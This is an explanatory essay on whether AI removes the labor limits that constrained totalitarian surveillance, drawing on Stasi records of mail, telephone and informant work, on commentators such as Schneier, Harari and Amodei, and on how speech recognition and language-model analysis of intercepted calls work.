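# AI and the labor limits of totalitarian surveillance

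## The claim that labor limited surveillance states

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of all or much of a population, usually by its government. In the twentieth century it was manual work. *The Digital Dictators* (Center for a New American Security, 2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, describes how the Stasi, communist East Germany's security service, did this work. Thousands of agents tapped telephones, infiltrated underground political groups and reported on families and friendships, while officers in post offices opened the mail. The labor bottleneck is the limit that the supply of such people sets on how many citizens a state can monitor.

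Some technologists, historians and political scientists now argue that artificial intelligence removes the labor limit on surveillance, because machines can do the listening and reading. If they are right, a government could afford to watch everyone, and a dictatorship that did so might become very hard to remove.

### What makes surveillance totalitarian

Ordinary policing starts from a crime or a suspect. A detective listens to one telephone for a few weeks and stops when the case closes. Totalitarian states try to watch everyone, and they use what they learn to decide whom to suspect. This surveillance extends to private life, including what people say at dinner, whom they trust, and what they would do if the government looked weak.

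In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt warned against treating totalitarian government as a modern form of tyranny, which European thought had long understood as lawless rule by one man, based on fear. A tyranny destroys public life, since subjects who cannot meet and speak cannot act together. On Arendt's account, totalitarian rule destroys private life as well. Totalitarian surveillance is defined by what a regime aims to do, so a state can practice it and still miss most of what its citizens say. This aim also makes labor especially important, because a totalitarian police force's work grows with the number of people and how much they talk, rather than with the number of crimes, as an ordinary force's does.

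Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies China's security apparatus, describes two ways to repress in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024). A government can crack down on unrest after it happens, or it can act against possible opponents before they organize, which Pei calls preventive repression. When China cracked down at Tiananmen in 1989, the government killed many people, lost its reputation abroad and showed its weakness. Pei thinks few smart regimes would choose a crackdown if they could avoid it. But prevention needs far more information, because the government has to identify possible protesters while they still look like everybody else.

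### From collection to enforcement

Surveillance is a chain of five kinds of work, and a shortage at any one of them holds up the rest.

| Stage | What it produces | Who did it before computers |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw material: recordings, copied letters, notes of movements, informants' reports | Wiretappers, postal officers, people who followed a target on foot, informants |
| Interpretation | An account of what the material means: who is speaking, about what, and with what attitude to the government | Listeners, transcribers, translators, analysts |
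| Triage | A shorter list of the people or messages that deserve further attention | Case officers and their superiors |
| Follow-up | A suspicion confirmed or dropped, and sometimes a warning or a new informant | Officers who checked facts, watched homes, questioned and recruited |
| Enforcement | An arrest, a punishment, a crowd broken up by force | Police, prosecutors, prison guards, soldiers |

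Suppose a letter mentions that an aunt's garden party has moved to Thursday. Opening and copying the letter takes a minute or two, but deciding whether "garden party" is code for something else requires someone who knows the family or has read the last ten letters. An informant in the family both collects and interprets the information, because they can tell the officer what people meant. This is one reason secret police forces valued informants so highly, and a microphone can only partly replace them.

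Computers made surveillance data easier to collect long before they made it easier to interpret. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) gives the example of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service whose mass collection Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Its director at the time wanted to "collect it all", and the agency gathered more than it could analyze in real time. When Congress asked for results, Ball writes, all the agency could show for billions of dollars was the discovery of one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball's other example is London, where cameras are everywhere and nobody watches most of the footage.

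### The argument

Set out as premises, the claim runs like this:

1. Surveillance needs interpretation as well as collection. A recording that nobody understands tells a government nothing.
2. Until recently, only people could interpret speech, writing and behavior.
3. Those people were scarce, and they had to be willing to do the work.
4. AI interprets cheaply, and no one has to persuade it to serve.
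5. Comprehensive monitoring, which means collecting and interpreting the communications and movements of nearly everyone, therefore becomes affordable.
6. Regimes that monitor comprehensively last longer.

Whether AI makes mass surveillance affordable depends on the cost of the whole system. Software may read a message for almost nothing, but the network it relies on can still be expensive. Pei told Cheung that it is unrealistic to expect high technology to save money. Facial recognition cameras in a dusty country need constant cleaning, and local governments that are already short of funds have to pay for maintenance and upgrades.

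The last premise is a political claim that a regime becomes entrenched, meaning harder to remove by any route, whether uprising, coup, negotiated change or succession. It does not follow from the other premises, because surveillance could become cheap without keeping anyone in power. Its main support so far is a correlation. In *The Tools of Dictatorship*, Frantz reports from work with Kendall-Taylor and Wright that dictatorships with more intense digital repression have tended to survive longer. Their comparison of surviving and collapsed regimes covers 2000 to 2017, before software could interpret ordinary language well. The causation may also run partly the other way, since a regime that is already stable and rich has the time and money to build systems for digital repression.

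### Capacity and cooperation

The premise that people were scarce and had to be willing joins two limits that can come apart.

The capacity constraint is a shortage of people to read, listen and follow up. According to Pei in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), the Stasi's 91,000 full-time officers amounted to 0.6 percent of East Germany's population, and a secret police force with the same share of China's population would have 8.4 million people.

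The cooperation constraint depends on the will of the people who do the work, who can refuse it, do it badly, leak what they know or change sides. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, treats this constraint as central to the danger in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that today's autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane humans are willing to be. A regime that could use machines to carry out its orders would escape those limits. Amodei also discusses capacity, writing that a sufficiently powerful AI could make sense of all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. He is describing systems more powerful than those of January 2026, and the list of silent dissenters is a conjecture about what they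 could infer.

The worry about obedience is much older than the technology. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) noted a forecast that robot soldiers would soon make human ones obsolete. Her later "On Violence", in a passage that opens the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), argues that even a totalitarian ruler whose chief instrument is torture needs a base of people who act together, namely the secret police and its informers. Arendt thought only robot soldiers could let one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button. In the Center's commentary, Roger Berkowitz adds that somebody must still build, program and maintain the machines, but he thinks electricians and programmers would find their part much easier to justify to themselves than soldiers and secret agents do. On that view, automation would still leave the regime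 dependent on people, though they would be further removed from its victims.

AI could relax one constraint and leave the other in place. A state whose software interprets every message sent in the country has solved its capacity problem, but it still cannot count on its staff if local officers warn their friends before an arrest. A state with obedient armed drones has the reverse problem if it does not know who is organizing against it.

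Each additional reader or informant increases a surveillance service's capacity but is also one more person who may talk, shirk or defect. A service that doubles its staff quickly will probably have to accept less reliable recruits. Software would avoid this tradeoff, at least for interpreting information, because a government can run more copies of a program without letting more people in on its secrets.

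### Who makes the claim, and in what form

The best-known recent version of the claim concerns capacity. In December 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguished spying from surveillance in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*. A private detective hired to spy on you would hide a microphone, tap your phone and report what you said. A detective hired for surveillance would report where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought. Phones, payment cards and apps made it cheap to compile surveillance reports on everyone, and cheap storage made it possible to keep them. A government could break into a phone with commercial spyware, but an employee still had to sort through what people had said on it. "Spying is limited by the need for human labor," Schneier wrote, and he argued that AI was about to change that.

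In terms of the five stages, Schneier's mass surveillance is collection applied to everyone, and mass spying adds interpretation. The two overlap somewhat, because one of his examples of mass surveillance is asking a database for every red sedan that used a certain road in the past month, which is already a simple kind of interpretation. That query needs no human reader because the data are structured. Ordinary speech and writing are not, so interpreting them required human readers before large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can read, summarize, classify and answer questions about it. With LLMs, an official could ask who has discussed a given topic this month, or who is planning to attend a protest.

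Schneier conceded that the tools miss important things and get others wrong, but replied that humans do too, and that software can run in millions of copies and keeps improving. His reply is fair about volume, but he overlooks that a million copies of one program, unlike a million separate clerks, will tend to make the same mistake.

By July 2026, Schneier was making the claim partly in the present tense. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* says that machines now do what "previously required human analysts", and that East Germany's "human-centric" network looks archaic by comparison. Schneier also extends the claim to follow-up and enforcement of minor rules, foreseeing systems that notice a person jaywalking, identify them, add the offense to a government record and issue a fine on the spot, all without an officer. The article gives more weight than before to chilling effects, drawing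 on a book by Jon Penney: people who expect to be watched censor themselves and conform. If that happens widely, a regime also saves labor because it has fewer offenders to pursue. Schneier argues for chilling effects from examples, such as the decades of private experiment that preceded the acceptance of same-sex relationships, and does not try to measure them.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari places the argument in a longer history in his book *Nexus* (2024). His central claim, in a passage that appears in Business Today's *From living rooms to borders* (2024), is that privacy was the default as long as humans had to monitor other humans, and that computers may end it. His usual example is Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu. In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that the Securitate, Ceaușescu's secret police, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers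 but still could not keep track of everyone all the time. He argues that a future Ceaușescu would not need millions of agents, because phones, cameras, microphones and drones could watch people, or millions of analysts, because AI could process the data and punish dissent.

The Wilson Center's *Inside the Securitate Archives* puts the number of full-time agents much lower, at about 14,000, and the number of part-time informers between 400,000 and 700,000. The smaller number of agents strengthens Harari's point about scarce staff. It also means that the Securitate relied even more on part-time informers than Harari's figures suggest, and it is harder to see how a phone could replace an informer than how software could replace a clerk.

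Harari's example of automated punishment is Iran, where cameras identify women who drive without a hijab and the authorities may then confiscate the car. L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian (2026) interpret the same case differently in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. Women kept defying the dress code, the cameras did not keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026, and the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Cameras had made it easy to identify people, but the regime's survival still depended on men who were willing to shoot.

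*Nexus* also presents a broader thesis about government. The Soviet Union sent all its information to the center, where officials could not process it fast enough and made bad decisions, especially about the economy. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari suggests that AI at the center might make such a system work, because AI improves with amounts of data that would overwhelm an official. He calls this a prominent hypothesis but points out that the AI would still make mistakes, and a dictatorship has no mechanism for correcting them.

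Political scientists had reached a similar position before LLMs were in wide use. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright argued in a piece published by CNAS that digital tools let rulers monitor more widely than the Stasi did, and with "far fewer resources", since no one has to pay a program to monitor text messages. Frantz concludes that regimes that could never have afforded a Stasi can buy the equipment and train a few officials to use it. By 2026 researchers were stating the claim in passing. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), for example, credits AI with "a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor required" for surveillance at scale.

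Not everyone accepts this claim. In *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2024), Pei maintains that China's system still depends mainly on labor and organization, despite its cameras. Anastasopoulos and Lian object that dissidents are so rare that even an accurate system, applied to everyone, would mostly flag innocent people, and officials would have to sort through them. Regimes also fall for reasons that watching the public may do little to prevent. Harari notes that autocrats have usually had more to fear from a powerful subordinate than from a democratic revolution.

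## How the Stasi gathered and read information, and where it ran short of staff

The Stasi (the Ministry for State Security, or MfS) is a good test of whether labor limited surveillance, because it was probably the largest secret police in the world relative to population. In *Was bedeutete es, ein Tschekist zu sein?*, a chapter of the German Federal Archives' reader on the Stasi, Gieseke estimates that it had roughly 91,000 full-time employees in October 1989, or one for every 180 East Germans, while the KGB had one for almost 600 Soviet citizens. If the Stasi could not read everything it could collect, less well-staffed services are unlikely to have done so.

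### Growth from 16,000 to 91,000

In June 1953 a strike by Berlin building workers grew into a national uprising, and it took Soviet tanks to put it down. The Stasi had not warned the ruling party, the SED. From then on, the Stasi reported to the party leadership on almost everything in the country, including train accidents, barn fires, pub brawls and jokes about the party leader, Walter Ulbricht.

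By 1956 the Stasi had about 16,000 staff. It grew fastest between 1968 and 1982, when relations with the West were improving. West Germans could visit their relatives again, Western correspondents reported from East Berlin, and teenagers on both sides became pen friends. The SED saw enemy influence in all these contacts and wanted them watched.

Most of the new staff did not work on dissidents. According to Gieseke, only a fairly small part of the service had dealt with opponents, critical writers and the churches since the 1960s, while mass surveillance and its paperwork required more and more people. The 91,000 also included passport officers at the border and the saleswomen in the housing estate where the Politburo lived. The ratio of one employee per 180 inhabitants therefore overstates how many people were available to read and listen. After 1983 Erich Mielke, the minister, could add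 very few posts because the state was in financial crisis.

The Stasi also had trouble finding people it trusted, which made its staff shortage worse. It suspected anyone who applied for a job of being an enemy spy, and it banned employees and their families from personal contact with the West. So it recruited from its own circles. More than half of its later recruits were the children of officials, and in the 1980s selection began in the seventh grade. Although pay was far above the East German average, young people from loyal families became less willing during the 1980s to accept the contact bans and the rules of conduct.

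Officers could seldom leave the Stasi, and those who did faced surveillance for life. The last execution of a Stasi employee for attempted espionage was in 1981. Despite these threats, staff sometimes broke the rules. Schmole, in *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*, describes how technicians from Department 26, the telephone and bugging department, took a video game and a calendar from a private flat in East Berlin while preparing it for listening in April 1983. Two colleagues from another department reported them, but the technicians only had to promise to make amends.

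The Stasi used some of its capacity to watch its own officers and informants. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection of documents with commentary, Department 26 bugged the flats where officers met informants to check whether the informants were reliable. It also eavesdropped on officers suspected of neglecting their duties.

### Mail

Department M, which controlled the mail, had 2,192 officers in October 1989, 516 of them in Berlin and the rest in the districts, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. They wore postal uniforms and worked under the cover name Department 12 of the post office, in rooms closed to ordinary postal workers inside the country's fifteen letter-sorting offices.

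All letters passed through these rooms, and officers made a first selection from the envelope alone. They looked for suspicious features, particular handwriting, and names and addresses that colleagues had posted on large search boards. They looked more closely at all international mail, at letters to and from East Berlin and the district capitals, and at the contents of mailboxes along transit routes.

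A courier then took the selected letters to a Stasi building, where staff steamed them open, read them, checked for secret writing, and copied or excerpted whatever seemed relevant. Unless they decided to keep a letter, they resealed it with glue and pressure and returned it to the post, within twelve hours if possible. Over the years, officers also built up a dense card index of who wrote to whom, which they supplemented from the police register of residents.

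Reading a letter took much longer than glancing at its envelope, so the Stasi had to choose which letters to read before it knew what they contained. A letter criticizing the regime had a fair chance of going through unread if the handwriting was ordinary and neither the sender nor the recipient was on a Stasi list.

In the reader's chapter on mail and telephones, Arno Polzin cites a thesis written inside the Stasi, according to which one searcher in the 1970s handled 4,000 to 6,000 items per shift and one analyst read about 800 letters a day. In an eight-hour day, this would allow five to seven seconds for each envelope and 36 seconds for each letter. Polzin finds it hard to believe that analysts regularly read 800. Letters differed in length and handwriting, and analysts had to judge them against a growing list of criteria.

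The Stasi automated part of this work. From the 1970s it increasingly used X-ray equipment and machines that opened and closed envelopes, and by the 1980s the Leipzig district office alone reportedly had the equipment to process up to 1,000 letters in a shift. Polzin points out that the Stasi lacked the staff to run the machines at that rate or to evaluate the contents, so multiplying this figure by the number of districts would be misleading. Faster opening shifted the labor shortage from collecting letters to interpreting them, and Department M's staff grew by 41.5 percent between 1979 and 1983, while the machines were spreading.

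Between 1984 and 1989, mail control officers took about 32 million West German marks out of letters and parcels for the state budget.

### Telephones and hidden microphones

Department M could put a whole street, factory or town under mail control, but Department 26 tapped telephones only for a named person or number. It acted on orders from other Stasi units, such as one investigating a dissident. Undercover officers or informants in the telephone exchange connected the line, a listening post recorded the calls, and an evaluator wrote a transcript or summary for the unit that had ordered the tap. The Stasi thus needed informants even to run its wiretaps. According to Schmole, the West German telephone experts who dismantled the department after 1989 put the number of informants in the telephone service at more than a thousand.

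In the 1960s evaluators listened through headphones and took notes by hand, or rewound a tape repeatedly to separate useful remarks from talk about family troubles. Later recorders started automatically when someone lifted the receiver. From 1986 a standard system called CEKO could monitor five subscribers at once, identify the numbers and record for two hours without an operator, but a person still had to listen to the tapes. Because tape was scarce, the department transcribed what it wanted and then reused the tape.

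According to Schmole, on a single day in October 1978 one evaluation unit tapped fourteen lines between West and East Berlin and recorded 783 calls. From these it drew 33 pieces of information that it considered important, including one plan to escape to the West, and 92 reports of moods and opinions. At most about 4 percent of the calls contained information the unit considered important, and somebody had to go through the rest to find them.

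District statistics for the first nine months of 1989 show how far recording had outgrown transcription.

| District | Calls tapped | Transcripts | Transcripts per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | 248,325 | 14,945 | 6.0 |
| Karl-Marx-Stadt | 444,000 | 10,266 | 2.3 |

A low share of transcripts does not prove a shortage of staff, since most calls were probably chatter not worth transcribing. The comparison between districts is stronger evidence. Karl-Marx-Stadt tapped almost 80 percent more calls than Leipzig but produced about a third fewer transcripts, so the number of transcripts did not depend on the number of taps. Leipzig tapped 177,702 calls in all of 1985, and its rate nearly doubled over the next four years.

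Historians disagree about how many phone calls the Stasi could monitor at once. Polzin writes that it could listen to at most 4,000 in the late 1980s, while Schmole writes that it could have almost 20,000 taps switched on at once in East Berlin alone. They may be counting different things, since a tap can be in place on a line that nobody is using. In either case, the equipment could handle many more calls than the staff could. Department 26 had just over 1,000 employees in the whole country, many of them technicians, and Polzin judges that the Stasi had far too few people to evaluate what it could record.

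In the early 1980s the department's growing work against West Germany left it without the staff and equipment to carry out surveillance orders at home. Mielke responded in 1983 by restricting the department to wired telephone traffic inside East Germany and giving its Western work to Main Department III, the radio intelligence service. Main Department III had more than 2,300 employees in 1989, and over 600 more in the districts.

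Many East Germans had no telephone to tap. At the end of the 1980s, the post office had 1.3 million unfilled applications for telephone lines, and the wait was ten years or more. The Stasi could use hidden microphones to listen to people at home, but these took long preparation. Technicians either broke in secretly or recruited a neighbor and drilled through the wall, and a radio or running water could still spoil the recording, as the Stasi-Mediathek notes.

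People generally believed that the Stasi heard more than it did. They often mistook a click on the phone line or a late letter for a sign of surveillance, and some greeted whoever might be listening. In a well-known joke, the authorities take away a man's telephone because he slandered the Stasi by saying on the phone that it was tapped. The belief probably made people careful about what they said, which also made listening to them less useful.

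### What informants were for

A government that punishes criticism has difficulty learning what its citizens think, because they hide it. In the reader's chapter on informants, Bernd Florath argues that the Stasi therefore had to be present, unrecognized, at pub tables and family parties. "Unofficial collaborator", or IM, was the Stasi's term for a secret informant whom an officer recruited, registered and ran. Ernst Wollweber, the minister before Mielke, called these informants the service's organs of breathing.

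Some people denounced neighbors or colleagues without being asked. The Stasi relied on them less and less because their stories were often unreliable and their motives unclear. It preferred sources it had chosen, instructed and checked. According to Florath, its network at the end of the 1980s was made up roughly as follows.

| Category | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Security informants (IMS) | Over 90,000 | Reported on an assigned area, usually their own workplace |
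| Experts (IME) | About 7,000 | Wrote specialist assessments, or served the Stasi from senior posts |
| Lead informants (FIM) | 4,500 | Instructed other informants on the spot |
| Informants with "enemy contact" (IMB) | Just under 4,000 | Entered groups that the Stasi considered hostile, spied on them and undermined them |
| Providers of cover (IMK) | Over 30,000 files | Lent flats, telephones or mailboxes for secret contacts |
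| Social collaborators for security (GMS) | Over 33,000 | Openly loyal citizens who also helped the Stasi in secret |

Fewer than 4,000 people, then, worked directly against opponents, but they did a great deal of damage. Informants such as Ibrahim Böhme, Wolfgang Schnur and Monika Haeger reported in detail on opposition groups for years and interpreted what they learned, as any well-placed informant could. They also carried out part of the follow-up themselves, by trying to split and paralyze the groups. But the Stasi could place few people so well. Most informants reported on ordinary workplaces, where opponents were rare.

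### Recruiting and losing informants

Recruiting an informant took an officer a good deal of time. The officer first secretly investigated the candidate's personality, interests and acquaintances, using the same methods the Stasi used on suspects. The officer then usually held several conversations with the candidate, setting small tasks along the way. The MfS's *Inoffizieller Mitarbeiter; Werbung* (1985), an entry in the ministry's internal dictionary, describes this as purposeful influence meant to create the motives the candidate needed. The recruit then normally wrote out a pledge by hand and chose a code name. After that, the two usually met in a safe flat, often one provided by an IMK, where the officer tried to talk the informant out of any remaining scruples.

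Main Department I, which watched the armed forces, had 2,223 posts in 1989, and half of them were for officers who ran informants. In 1987 it had 22,585 informants and GMS, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, or about twenty for each of these officers. An officer who met all twenty once a month would have had a meeting almost every working day, and would also have had to write up the meetings and check what the informants had said. More informants would have required more officers, but the Stasi could hardly hire any after 1983.

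The Stasi needed willing informants, so it seldom used blackmail. Florath writes that blackmailed informants had too often proved unreliable and that the service preferred people who believed in what they were doing. Officers also appealed to ambition, the attraction of playing secret agent, or a wish to help solve serious crimes. Some recruited people angry about arbitrary treatment by officials, presenting secret reports as a way to put it right. Others made candidates work off past misconduct. Many people agreed because they were afraid to refuse.

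The Stasi had its own evidence that consent mattered. A doctoral dissertation from the Stasi's college, by a man named Hempel, reports a survey of informants, and the Stasi-Mediathek reproduces some of its tables. Among informants who felt they had agreed freely, 76.0 percent were ready to continue and 1.7 percent wanted to stop. Among those who felt they had not agreed freely, only 46.8 percent were ready to continue without reservations, and 6.4 percent wanted to stop. Informants had good reason to sound loyal when the Stasi was asking, so true willingness was probably lower in both groups, but this bias does not as easily explain the difference between them.

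Believers in the regime were at a serious disadvantage as informants because critics of the government did not confide in them. About half of all IMs belonged to the ruling SED, compared with 18.5 percent of adults. The problem was worst with the GMS, whose loyalty was public knowledge. The Stasi tried to recruit people who seemed less close to the party, but their commitment was less certain and they needed more persuasion and checking. Finding an informant who was both reliable and well placed usually took luck or years of work.

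Informants who stayed served an average of six to ten years or more, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Others agreed to inform but delivered little, and officers closed their files with notes such as "unproductive", "without prospects" or "unreliable". The MfS's *Inoffizieller Mitarbeiter; Beendigung der Zusammenarbeit* (1985), another entry in the same dictionary, lists further reasons for ending work with an informant, including persistent dishonesty, flat refusal, long illness, marriage and childcare. Before letting an informant go, the officer had to check whether the Stasi could use them in some other way.

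The surest way for informants to stop working for the Stasi was to tell somebody, such as a friend or a pastor, because this made them useless as agents. Many did so in the 1980s. The Stasi then usually broke off contact and archived the file. In some cases it persecuted the person instead, and might even expose them as an informant to ruin their reputation.

Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2010) retells a case from a talk by Helmut Müller-Enbergs, who compiled the standard statistics on the Stasi's informants (IMs). A school caretaker caught a boy who had broken in to steal the class register. The caretaker, the school's only informant, called his officer instead of the police. The boy agreed to report on his teacher, but wrote nothing and missed the meeting. When the officer demanded an explanation, the boy said he had learned at home not to tell on people. The Stasi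 left him alone, and he later studied medicine.

One boy's luck does not prove that refusal was generally safe. Officers threatened informants with serious consequences if they stopped, and deliberately kept them from knowing what would actually happen. Each person had to decide without knowing how others had fared. The Stasi got more cooperation this way than it would have through its actual punishments alone, but it could not make frightened people into good sources.

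### How many informants there were

Most archive research uses a figure of 189,000 informants for the end of the 1980s, about twice the number of full-time staff. Popular accounts often give far higher totals, partly because some count everyone who informed at any point in forty years rather than only those registered on a single day.

In *Stasi konkret* (2013), the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued that the Stasi had about 109,000 informants (IMs), not 189,000. *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2013), the German government's reply to a parliamentary question, explains where the two figures come from. At the end of 1988 the Stasi counted 109,281 IMs, excluding the IMK and GMS. Researchers add about 30,000 IMK, 33,000 GMS and 15,000 informants of the HV A, the foreign intelligence branch, which brings the total close to 189,000. The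 Stasi's figure may already include the HV A informants, in which case the larger total counts them twice.

Kowalczuk left out the IMK because many safe flats involved no informant, and the GMS because many of them dealt with the Stasi much as ordinary officials did. The Stasi records authority (BStU), where he worked, then examined a sample of the files. Its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) found 502 usable files on safe flats and similar premises. In 245 of them (49 percent), the Stasi had rented or borrowed the premises without recruiting anyone as an IMK. Of the 257 files with a recruited civilian, only 71 contained reports to the Stasi, and 33 of those included information about individuals.

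The true share of empty files may have been lower, because officers could have selectively destroyed files on real people in late 1989. In its own statistics for 1988, the Stasi classed only a fifth of such premises as having no informant.

The authority also read the files of all 144 GMS in the district of Nordhausen. Thirteen files contained no reports, and 51 GMS reported only on matters connected with their work. But another 43 also reported on people or events from their private lives, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole category.

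The BStU concluded that it should keep both categories in the total and explain more clearly what the total means. The Stasi was counting files, and many files on supposedly active informants of every category lay untouched in officers' steel cabinets for long periods. The 189,000 total is the better starting point for estimating how many people had agreed to help the Stasi in some form, though it is somewhat too high. Kowalczuk's 109,000, about one informant for every 150 inhabitants, is better for estimating how many had the job of supplying information, but it still includes people who supplied none.

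### The Gestapo and the Securitate

The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, had about 32,000 employees at its largest, for a population several times that of East Germany. It relied heavily on voluntary denunciations from the public. These took almost no work to collect, but the Gestapo could not choose who was denounced, and many denunciations came from private quarrels. The Stasi had little trust in volunteers and used a much larger staff to gain more control over its sources.

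By the Wilson Center's figures, Romania's Securitate had between 29 and 50 part-time informers per full-time agent, while the Stasi had about two per employee. The Romanian count may well include many inactive people, as the East German one does. Even if every Securitate agent had only run informers, each would have had more than the roughly twenty handled by an officer in the Stasi's military department, and so less time to meet each one, check their stories and read their reports.

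## Automated listening and reading

Software can now do the listening for which the Stasi needed human evaluators, and it can also translate, summarize and file what it hears.

Suppose a woman calls her brother and tells him in their regional dialect that their aunt's garden party has moved to Thursday and that he should bring Karim's loudspeakers. A modern system would process the call roughly as follows.

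| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Audio capture | The signal from the telephone network | A recording, with both numbers, the time and the length of the call |
| Speech recognition | The recording | A written transcript in the dialect |
| Speaker identification | The recording and a store of known voices | A probable name for each speaker, with a score |
| Translation | The transcript | The same conversation in the officer's language |
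| Analysis by an LLM | The translation, the call details and sometimes earlier calls | A summary, a list of names, places and plans, and a relevance score |
| Filing and query | All of the above, plus an officer's question | An answer in plain words, ideally with links to the calls behind it |

### From sound to answer

Speech recognition software cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the energy at each pitch, and estimates which words most likely produced the pattern. It relies heavily on which words usually follow one another. This helps on a noisy line, but it also means the software may replace an unusual name with a common word that sounds similar. It will probably transcribe "Thursday" correctly but may miss the surname an officer would want.

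A telephone number identifies a line but not the speaker, so software identifies speakers by turning their speech into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that represents the characteristics of a voice, and comparing it with stored voiceprints. A common measure of how alike two voiceprints *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is close to 1 when the voices are very similar. Someone must choose the threshold score that counts as a match. A strict threshold leads to missed matches when a person has a cold or a bad connection, while a loose one leads to false matches between people with similar voices, such as sisters. Engineers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

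The LLM receives the translated text and instructions about what to look for. For this call, it might report that a family event has moved to Thursday, list the aunt and Karim as people mentioned, and give the call a low score.

When an officer later asks who has been talking about an event on Thursday, a search program picks out passages that seem relevant, and the LLM writes an answer from those rather than rereading every call in the country. If the search misses the garden party, the answer will leave it out with no sign that anything is missing.

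### What keyword search missed

American intelligence agencies could search speech long before they had LLMs. Drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, Dan Froomkin reported in The Intercept in 2015 that the National Security Agency could turn phone calls into rough transcripts and search them. Its analysts had celebrated an early version as "Google for Voice" almost a decade earlier. With such a search, analysts don't have to listen to everything, but they have to guess the right words in advance and then read or listen to the results.

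A search for "protest" would miss the garden party and return a man complaining that his wife protests whenever he smokes. Irony and exaggeration cause similar errors, since people often say they could kill a relative. Schneier notes that Chinese censors' word filters were coarse and easy to get around. He also thinks the limited value of keywords is almost certainly why Google stopped using the text of people's emails to choose advertisements.

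An LLM can use context. If earlier calls show that the aunt lives in a fourth-floor flat, and six people who are not her relatives also mention her garden party, the model may infer that the phrase stands for something else. It can do so only if the state has kept the earlier calls and the system finds the relevant ones.

Some questions an officer could ask have no keyword to search for. To uncover an organization's structure, Schneier suggests looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, and then for everyone those people pass the instructions on to. To find a person's confidants, the officer would look at whom that person tells secrets to.

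### How often the software is wrong

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate. It compares the software's transcript with a careful human one and counts the words that the software replaced (*S*), dropped (*D*) or inserted (*I*), as a share of the *N* words actually spoken:

Word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

This measure gives every word the same weight. Dropping "not" from "We are not going to the square on Thursday" gives an error rate of 11 percent, and so does writing "a square" for "the square", though only the first mistake could get somebody arrested.

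Error rates depend heavily on who is talking and how. By NVIDIA's figures, its speech model Canary-Qwen, released in 2025, got fewer than 2 percent of words wrong in clear English audiobook recordings but about 10 percent wrong in recordings of meetings. Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports that professional transcribers got 5.9 percent of words wrong when strangers discussed an assigned topic by telephone, and 11.3 percent when friends and relatives talked freely. Microsoft's software did about as well on both. Intercepted calls are mostly of the second kind, so some of the errors come from the way people talk to those they know well, and better software may not remove them.

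Smaller languages used to be a serious obstacle to automated listening because little recorded speech existed for training. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages. Meta reports that the system got fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong in 78 percent of those languages. Counting wrong characters is more lenient than counting wrong words, since one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, and Meta did not test the system on tapped phone calls. Still, a minority can no longer count on the authorities being unable to understand its language.

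Mistakes also accumulate from one step to the next. If speech recognition, speaker identification, translation and analysis each handled 95 percent of calls correctly, and their mistakes were independent, all four would be right for about 81 percent of calls (0.95⁴). An LLM can repair some transcription errors from context, as a human reader does, but it can also confidently misinterpret a call because speech recognition got a name wrong.

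How well an LLM classifies political speech depends on the question. Human readers mostly agree on whether a message criticizes the government, so researchers can compare the model's answers with theirs. Intent is much harder to test because most people who talk about doing something never do it, and others act without having talked about it. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's Unit 8200 from 2021 to 2024, made this point about Palestinians who attacked Israelis with kitchen knives or cars. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* quotes his book as saying that sometimes the attacker "doesn't even know a day before". Even a perfect transcript of everything such an attacker had said the previous week might contain no plan.

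### Unit 8200

The most detailed public account of such a system concerns Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence service. Israel is not a dictatorship, but its army rules the Palestinians of the West Bank, who cannot vote in Israeli elections, and has tried to monitor nearly all of them. Most of the account comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence sources who spoke to +972 Magazine, its Hebrew-language partner Local Call and the Guardian, and from leaked Microsoft documents.

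After a wave of attacks in 2015 by people unknown to the security services, Sariel wanted to start "tracking everyone, all the time", according to an officer who served under him. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. In 2022 it began moving recordings to Microsoft's cloud, aiming to store a million calls an hour. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio.

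Someone who listened for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through 2,000 hours. Hearing 200 million hours once would take 100,000 people a year, more than the entire staff of the Stasi. Some of the data may not be telephone calls, and it is unclear how much belongs to Unit 8200, but even a tenth as much would be far too much for people to listen to.

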